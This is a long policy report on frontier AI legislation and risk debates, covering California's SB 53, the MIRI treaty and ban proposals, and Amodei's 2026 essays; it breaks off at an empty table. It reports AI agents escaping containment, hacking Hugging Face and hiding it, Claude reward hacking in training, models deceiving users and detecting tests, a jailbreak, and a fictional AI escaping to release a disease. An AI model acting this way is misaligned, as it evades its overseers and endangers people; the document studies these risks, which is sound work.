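Opponents of SB 53 also used the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted its warning about small developers to argue that the bill should not single out large ones. They described this argument as consistent with their position on SB 1047, which they had taken before the report existed, so their use of the report was symbolic.

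The Assembly committee's analysis also cites two of the accounts discussed earlier, AI 2027 and Altman's "The Intelligence Age", in footnotes about when AGI might arrive. No provision of the bill depends on either forecast. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, registered support for the bill.

### Objections from three sides

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and open to subjective interpretation. The other business groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error without being given time to correct it. That maximum fine is only 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large", so a single fine would hardly threaten its business. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because nobody has much experience judging when a model poses a "specific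 and substantial danger".

Critics who wanted a stronger law thought Wiener had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply by following a weak plan. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

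Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, similarly criticized the limits on who qualifies for protection. An engineer who discovers a danger but is not responsible for safety would have to rely on older laws. Anthropic, which supported the bill, responded to the general criticism by arguing that without legal duties, competition could push companies to cut back their voluntary safety work and disclosure.

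Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in every state. President Trump issued an order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged state regulation of AI. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to pass no rules of its own while telling states not to act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Anthropic would also have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. The tobacco case supports Wiener's view, since weak federal rules on cigarettes overrode stronger state ones. As a compromise, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with federal rules at least as strict as its own.

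### New York, Illinois and the first year

By October 2026, New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) had enacted their own frontier AI laws, also built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose co-authors include Singer and Cuéllar, credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws.

California influenced the final terms of New York's law more than the state's decision to legislate. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that California and New York were already considering bills that would require published safety plans and annual outside audits. New York's RAISE Act passed both houses before California's SB 53 reached its final votes. The version that passed was stricter than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, protection for contractors, and penalties of up to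 $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before signing it in December 2025.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents, so companies had to report them using contact details on a state website, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explained.

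In the law's first prominent test, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho reported. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception qualifies only if it is aimed at the model's developer and materially increases catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of harming more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. An intrusion that injures nobody can easily fall outside these criteria. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

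Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition of incidents, so that trivial reports would not hide serious ones. But they also wanted officials to review the definition often, and suggested giving agencies the power to widen it. SB 53 does not give agencies that power, and its annual review covers the definitions of models and developers, not of incidents. As a result, although the law was meant to collect evidence, it did not require a report on the sort of event that legislators needed to know about.

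Ziosi and her co-authors now call SB 53 a "critical first step". They want more capacity for outside evaluation, fuller incident reports, and preparation for AI that does its own research. On 18 November 2026 the state went further and recommended legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). By then Amodei, whose company had supported SB 53, had also concluded that transparency was no longer enough. The proposals would bring California closer to the approach of SB 1047, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to sign them into law.

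## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the case for a ban

California's SB 53 lets developers build models of any capability, as long as they publish a safety plan and follow it. Two veteran researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), think governments should instead ban the most capable systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

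Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. In November, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, set out the proposed ban as a treaty that governments could sign, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

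### The argument in four premises

1. **Developers grow AI and do not design it.** Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well, and the developers end up with a system that works for reasons they mostly cannot explain.

Few researchers dispute this description, but many doubt that it matters so much. They point out that farmers bred useful dogs without knowing about genes, and that researchers can now find some of the features inside a model and switch them on. Scher and colleagues answer that researchers still do not understand most of a model's inner workings. Nobody can edit the weights to give a model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training.

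2. **Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting.** Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Their descendants still like sweetness, but now they make sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. A model trained to help people might likewise acquire wants that lead to helpful behaviour in training and to something very different once it has more options.

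80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists three critiques of the book, all of which bear on this premise. The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that evolution had no plan, whereas developers can test a model in thousands of situations and train it away from seeking power. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues that an AI with strange motives is safe enough if it reliably refuses to seize control. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run an AI company, say the theory is unfalsifiable because its defenders can explain both good and bad behaviour.

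MIRI replies that developers have failed at much easier tasks. Models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their assignments, despite their developers' best efforts. These failures show that training is unreliable, but they don't show that it tends to produce goals that would lead an AI to kill people.

3. **A more capable system would win a conflict.** A beginner playing chess against the program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of people facing a superintelligence. They tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and eventually releases an engineered disease, but they stress that the real method would probably be one nobody had thought of.

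Chess players start with equal forces, though, and a program left with only its king cannot win however well it plays. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore limit what AI systems can access. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could gain the resources it lacks by making money online and paying people to do physical work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide what they were doing. The incident is good evidence that AI can escape containment, but much weaker evidence that it could then defeat everyone trying to stop it.

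4. **There may be no second attempt.** Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems help only so far, because a system that cannot take over has never faced the choice that matters most.

MacAskill thinks this assumes a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many smaller failures first, as they did in 2026, and they can use each generation of AI to help align the next. Scher and colleagues answer that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and one strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on AI to do alignment research, because computers can't check that research the way they can check a mathematical proof.

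Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion, but the case for a ban requires much less certainty. A reader who gives each premise a 56 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance of extinction at about 10 percent. Scher and colleagues say that a 10 percent chance would be unacceptable in any other field. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A critic can accept the 10 percent estimate and still oppose a ban by arguing that its drawbacks would be too great or that it would not work.

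### The benefits a ban would delay

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence could do the things Amodei hopes for. Yudkowsky first set out to build one, and both would like to see it exist some day. On their premises, however, the first company to succeed would get no cures, because the system would pursue its own goals. The draft treaty therefore postpones superintelligence instead of giving it up. People could keep using existing chatbots, and regulators could exempt medical AI and self-driving cars.

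The delay might last decades, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that powerful AI could prevent half of those deaths, starting immediately, and that a ban would remove a 10 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. A delay of up to about 27 years would then save more lives than it lost, on average. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent, the limit would be less than three years. People who also count future generations will accept a much longer delay, though they will accept less if they doubt that the ban would hold.

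### The draft treaty

The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model and the number of chips that anyone can keep without supervision. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when the draft appeared.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and only listed methods are allowed |
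| Training a model | Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10²³ | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the limit. The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could train a small model unnoticed, but secretly training a forbidden one on so few chips would be impractically slow.

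Better algorithms would undermine these limits. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, then after a little more than four years, a training run at the treaty's upper limit would produce a model that would have needed a hundred times as much computing power at the start. The treaty therefore also bans research into better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors would interview such researchers and track where they work.

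The United States and China would run the system through an executive council on which each has a veto. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Governments would have 120 days to register their larger clusters, and inspectors would then monitor those clusters continuously. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The restrictions would stay until alignment researchers had years of success and broad agreement that their methods worked.

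If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a similar threat of sabotage, but with a numerical limit, governments would know much more clearly what would provoke an attack.

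### Where it could fail

The inspection rules are weakest against the two countries most able to break them. A surprise inspection at a suspected site needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious. But neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

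Secret clusters are another weakness. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If forbidden research continued, the limits would have to fall until they covered ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of escalation from nonproliferation.

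The treaty would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, but reply that the race to build superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. But those people would have control only if someone had solved alignment in time, which MIRI considers unlikely.

Parts of the draft are already out of date. It lets companies keep running their existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research, so a treaty would also need to restrict what existing models do. Scher and colleagues expected such restrictions to require more invasive monitoring.

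Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for a ban. Amodei, who has criticised "doomerism" about AI, calls even a pause infeasible and undesirable. Even the AI Futures Project's Plan A is less restrictive than a ban, since it lets companies keep developing AI.

### The statement of October 2025

Five weeks after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter call for a ban. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), more than 700 people had signed at the launch on 22 October, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Richard Branson. The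 institute was especially pleased to have both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates.

The two conditions give this text a test for ending the halt, which the 2023 letter lacked. They also set it apart from the book. Under the second condition, the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, so people worried about jobs or the power of technology companies could sign without expecting extinction. But the statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agreed, how anyone would measure public support, and how governments would enforce the ban. The draft treaty, published a month later, proposes a way to enforce one.

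### Endorsements and a bill that names the book

Several former American officials praised the book. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. MIRI's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* adds Fiona Hill, formerly of the National Security Council, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. All four had left those posts, so their praise is not itself an example of policymakers using the book, though it may have helped the book reach officials.

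Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, has made the clearest use of the book by a serving legislator. He held it up at a hearing and recommended it. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a document from his office, he says the book's title summarises the risk and that he developed his bill in consultation with Soares. The bill would pay for research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology into detecting and preventing AI systems that form their own goals. Sherman considers a future pause unlikely, and the bill does not propose one.

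Sherman was already worried about AI in 2007, when he said in a speech that engineered intelligence was potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Holding up the book was therefore a symbolic use of it, in support of a view he already held. The consultation comes closer to instrumental use, although Sherman's office does not say which provisions came from Soares. The bill's concern with "self-awareness" probably did not come from the book, because the book's argument is about AIs pursuing goals, which does not require consciousness.

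### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints their press release, the bill would:

- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence;
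- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a process for reviewing models;
- have that department monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty";
- make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

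The bill's corporate penalty would let a court force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Developers would also need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence in September. In an early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably covered models already on sale. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A court would still have to decide what counts as a domain, and a developer might not know until after training whether a model met the definition. The treaty avoids that uncertainty by counting computing operations,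 but it would also ban many harmless models.

The ban is also permanent, whereas the treaty and the October statement set conditions for lifting theirs. It would bind American companies before China had agreed to anything, so MIRI itself estimates that it would gain about six months unless an international deal followed.

The sponsors' announcements do not mention the book. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites recent incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems, and the three companies' earlier promises to stop if their models became unsafe. To introduce the bill, the sponsors turned to staff at AI companies. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), quotes Juan Felipe Cerón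 Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

Sanders had been relying on experts and company leaders for months. In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of data centres. Its findings cite the October statement and quote company leaders, including Amodei, who opposes a halt. In April he brought together American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol to discuss existential risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

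The one hint that MIRI's work reached the bill is a similar phrase. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and the Associated Press describes the bill as covering systems able to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The similarity suggests that somebody involved in the bill had read the treaty or a text based on it. Confirming that would take an earlier draft of the bill or an account from the staff who wrote it.

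The bill has little chance in a Congress that Republicans control. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November, in response to a new essay by Amodei. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

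## Amodei's 2026 essays on risk and policy

Amodei takes the possibility of extinction seriously but thinks a ban would fail. In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, he described what could go wrong with powerful AI and asked for light regulation. By June, when he published "Policy on the AI Exponential", he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Two days later, the Trump administration forced his company to withdraw two of its models, using a method he had not proposed and did not like.

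### Three rules and a forecast

Amodei begins the January essay with three rules for discussing risk. The first is to avoid "doomerism", meaning treating catastrophe as inevitable or thinking about it in "a quasi-religious way". He blames sensational commentators in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left policymakers more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers. The second rule is to acknowledge uncertainty, since AI may advance more slowly than he expects and some of the dangers may never appear. The third is to intervene "as surgically as possible", because regulation often backfires and burdens people who doubt the danger exists. He adds that strong evidence of risk would justify strong regulation.

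Frazier urged legislators to show the same humility by adding sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless they renew it. He said members of Congress had asked him about exaggerated claims, such as entire jobs disappearing immediately.

Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. He based this on a decade of steady improvement and on the amount of Anthropic's code that AI was already writing. He thought AI might be building its successors without help in as little as a year or two. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, objected that simply extending METR's time-horizon trend gives a slower forecast of about five years before AI can reliably complete software tasks that take a person a year.

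Amodei's predicted dates for powerful AI have also moved later over time. In October 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The January essay implies 2027 or early 2028, and by June he considered it likely if the trend continued for "a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The earlier statements described how soon it could arrive, so they have not been proved wrong, but only the June prediction is definite enough to test.

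### The five risks

Amodei imagines his "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

Amodei thinks highly capable AI models might have aims of their own. He rejects the theory that, because power helps with almost any task, training inevitably teaches AI to seek it. In his view, models learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and later training selects among them, sometimes badly. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve extinction for eating animals. A very capable model would be dangerous if even a few such behaviours were both persistent and destructive.

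His best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began misbehaving in other ways. The other misbehaviour stopped when researchers told Claude cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the training. Critics say experiments like this entrap the model. Amodei replies that this one used real training environments, and that ordinary training may contain other traps that developers will recognise only afterwards.

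As a defence, Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the character and values it should have, and examines the model's internal workings for signs of deception. Amodei also wants companies to monitor their models and publish what goes wrong, and wants laws to make less careful companies do the same. He thought Anthropic could feasibly train Claude in 2026 so that it "almost never" violated the spirit of its constitution. By September, Sanders and Casar had cited an incident in which Anthropic's AI broke into another company's systems.

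Even an obedient AI could help people who want to kill. Someone able to make a biological weapon today is probably a trained scientist with a career to lose. The people most drawn to mass murder usually lack the skill, and Amodei fears that AI will give it to them. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that few disturbed individuals would have the patience for a process lasting months, even with help. But if only one person in a billion tried each year, that would be about eight attempts annually.

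Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous answers, and on some models the filters account for nearly 5 percent of running costs. Competitors could save money by removing theirs, which is one reason Amodei expects that a law will be needed. He also wants companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their orders. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

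Governments could use AI to seize or keep power. With drones and automated surveillance, a dictator would no longer need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He offers less evidence for this risk, pointing to China's existing surveillance and to drones in Ukraine, then reasoning about what much better AI would add. He would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He would also help democracies defend themselves with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

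Amodei repeated his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He argued that displaced workers used to move into work that machines could not do, but AI is improving at finance, consulting and law at once, so a graduate shut out of one may find the others closed too. Developers also often fix AI's remaining weaknesses within months. He cited programming, where AI went from struggling with a single line to writing nearly all of some engineers' code in about two years. He agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing workers when he gave the warning.

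Amodei also worries about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of American output, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei proposes better data on jobs, more philanthropy, and progressive taxes. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

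The fifth category covers the side effects of rapid progress. Biologists might learn to alter human minds, people might let AI direct their lives, and many might lose their sense of purpose. Early signs include delusions and romantic attachments involving chatbots. Amodei mainly proposes using trustworthy AI to help people anticipate such problems, which would work only if developers had already dealt with the first category of risk.

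### The criticism and his replies

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found Amodei's essay useful for newcomers but unfair to people more worried than Amodei. He called some of its descriptions of their views a clear strawman and called "doomerism" a slur. He thought the phrase "autonomy risks" let readers avoid considering the possibility that everyone dies.

Greenblatt, who put the chance of an AI takeover at around 40 percent, objected more specifically that Amodei draws his lessons from current models and considers AI only up to the level of his imagined geniuses. Greenblatt expects AI that automates its own research to pass that level quickly, and the behaviour of current models may be a poor guide to how later systems behave.

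Amodei acknowledges in the essay that many people have studied the risks soberly for years. He objects to people who treat a neat theory as proof, because he has seen many such theories fail in a decade of working with AI. His objection applies to claims that extinction is inevitable, but not to Greenblatt's view that a takeover is slightly less likely than not.

A second criticism is that the essay's caution suits Anthropic. Mowshowitz recalled that the company had used the same argument for surgical rules against SB 1047, which he thought was already remarkably surgical. In June Amodei attributed his mixed feelings about the bill to Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. He said fixed requirements could take up nearly all of the company's compliance work while missing the biggest risks.

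Amodei also answers people who had advised him, for the company's sake, to stop criticising the government. He writes that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke out. This shows that speaking out did not ruin the company, but also that he gave up little by doing so. He gives stronger evidence of sincerity by listing AI companies among the possible threats and proposing rules that would bind his own. His case for chip controls is harder to judge, because the controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not they made anyone safer.

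The third criticism concerns China. Mowshowitz supports export controls but thinks Amodei's adversarial tone makes a good outcome less likely, and he reads the essay as a commitment to keep racing. Greenblatt adds that autocracies have more reason to hurry if democracies seem to plan to use AI to undermine them. He thinks the two sides could verify a slowdown, for example by each destroying a large share of its computing power.

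Amodei replies that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt, so autocracies would carry on while democracies stopped. He would deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to work on safety. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. He may be right about enforcement, but the January essay does not examine any inspection scheme, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. His own rule about uncertainty should also apply to his claim that a halt can't be enforced.

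### Why transparency was no longer enough

In June Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had provided the strong evidence by showing that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He thought transparency laws such as SB 53 had made sense while nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them. He now wanted binding rules soon, because Congress can take several years to act and AI might become powerful sooner.

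Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, since aircraft are also essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed. Outside experts would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw one already on sale. The evidence he cited was strongest for cyberattacks. He said biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind, so he was asking for some rules before the evidence for them was strong. This standard is looser than the one he set in January, but reasonable if laws take years to pass.

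AI evaluators lack the decades of accident records that aviation inspectors can use alongside agreed standards, and models, unlike aircraft, can increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's plan needed to work, including qualified assessors and ways to measure risk, did not yet exist. Amodei's plan depends on the same things.

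### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either have more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has almost no revenue.

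These developers would publish a safety plan, certify each year that they had followed it, and report on their overall risks every six months. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would see the full risk report and the company's best models, then publish a review. Because companies might look for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The law would protect whistleblowers who are contractors as well as those who are employees. California's legislators had removed protection for contractors from SB 53.

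Anthropic left open how to block a model. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, denied an evaluator enough time or access, or deployed a model that an assessment had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid new releases, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first.

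The framework's definition of a reportable incident is close to California's, so it too would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened a month later.

### Jobs, medicines, liberties and allies

Anthropic published a separate plan for job losses, with measures that depend on the unemployment rate. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it has three tiers:

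- **Around 5 percent:** investment accounts for every child at birth, training subsidies, and wage insurance, which makes up part or all of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.
- **Around 10 percent:** larger unemployment benefits and help with basic needs.
- **Above historic highs:** new taxes and ways to share wealth, such as a universal basic income.

The company also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI and the economy, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. An unemployment trigger is simple, but it could miss job losses confined to junior workers, which might not raise the overall unemployment rate.

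Amodei wants less regulation of medicines developed with AI than of AI itself. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects there to be more new candidates than the process can handle. He asks regulators to decide now what proof they would need to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, or existing patient data in place of a new control group. He also wants them to prepare to accept biomarkers for ageing and brain disease, which would address the slowest step in the Alzheimer's example.

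To protect civil liberties, Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and subject those used abroad to oversight by courts and senior commanders. He would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to get around privacy protections. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action the right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

On foreign policy, Amodei again proposes an alliance of democracies, whose members would now also coordinate safety rules and defend one another. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The Decoder called this Cold War logic. Amodei would let any country join if it met the alliance's standards, and he hopes every country eventually will. But one standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, so China would have to change how it governs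 before it could join. Until then, the alliance would try to deny it chips.

### The executive order and the Commerce Department's letter

President Trump signed an order on AI on 2 June, eight days before the essay appeared. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Amodei welcomed it as a small step towards what he wanted.

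On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

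According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the concern to be about Fable 5. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish its order. Outsiders therefore could not judge who was right. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

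The administration had now blocked a model, as Amodei thought governments should be able to do, but without the process he wanted. Anthropic's framework would have allowed a block only after one of its listed violations, such as an assessment that found significant risk despite the safeguards, and would have let the company go to court quickly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing. It also raised the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to Claude's military use. By 26 June OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said this confirmed that the "voluntary" order had created involuntary approval.

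### Bills that resemble the proposals

In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The newsletter writer Settra (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner proposed testing before release and a fund for displaced workers that same month.

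Both proposals resemble Amodei's, but this does not show that he influenced them. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Hugging Face intrusion also gave legislators a reason to act that July.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would send government auditors to test AI models and involve federal courts in blocking dangerous ones. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) linked the new urgency to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Trump said existing powers were adequate, which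 suggested he would not sign new rules.

The best-documented route from the June proposals to Congress is Anthropic's lobbying. In October the company confirmed that it had drafted a bill based on its framework, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes it as saying it had been promoting the framework to federal and state lawmakers since June. If a member of Congress introduces the bill, that will be a clear case of instrumental use. The table compares the draft with the other measures.

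| Measure | Testing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
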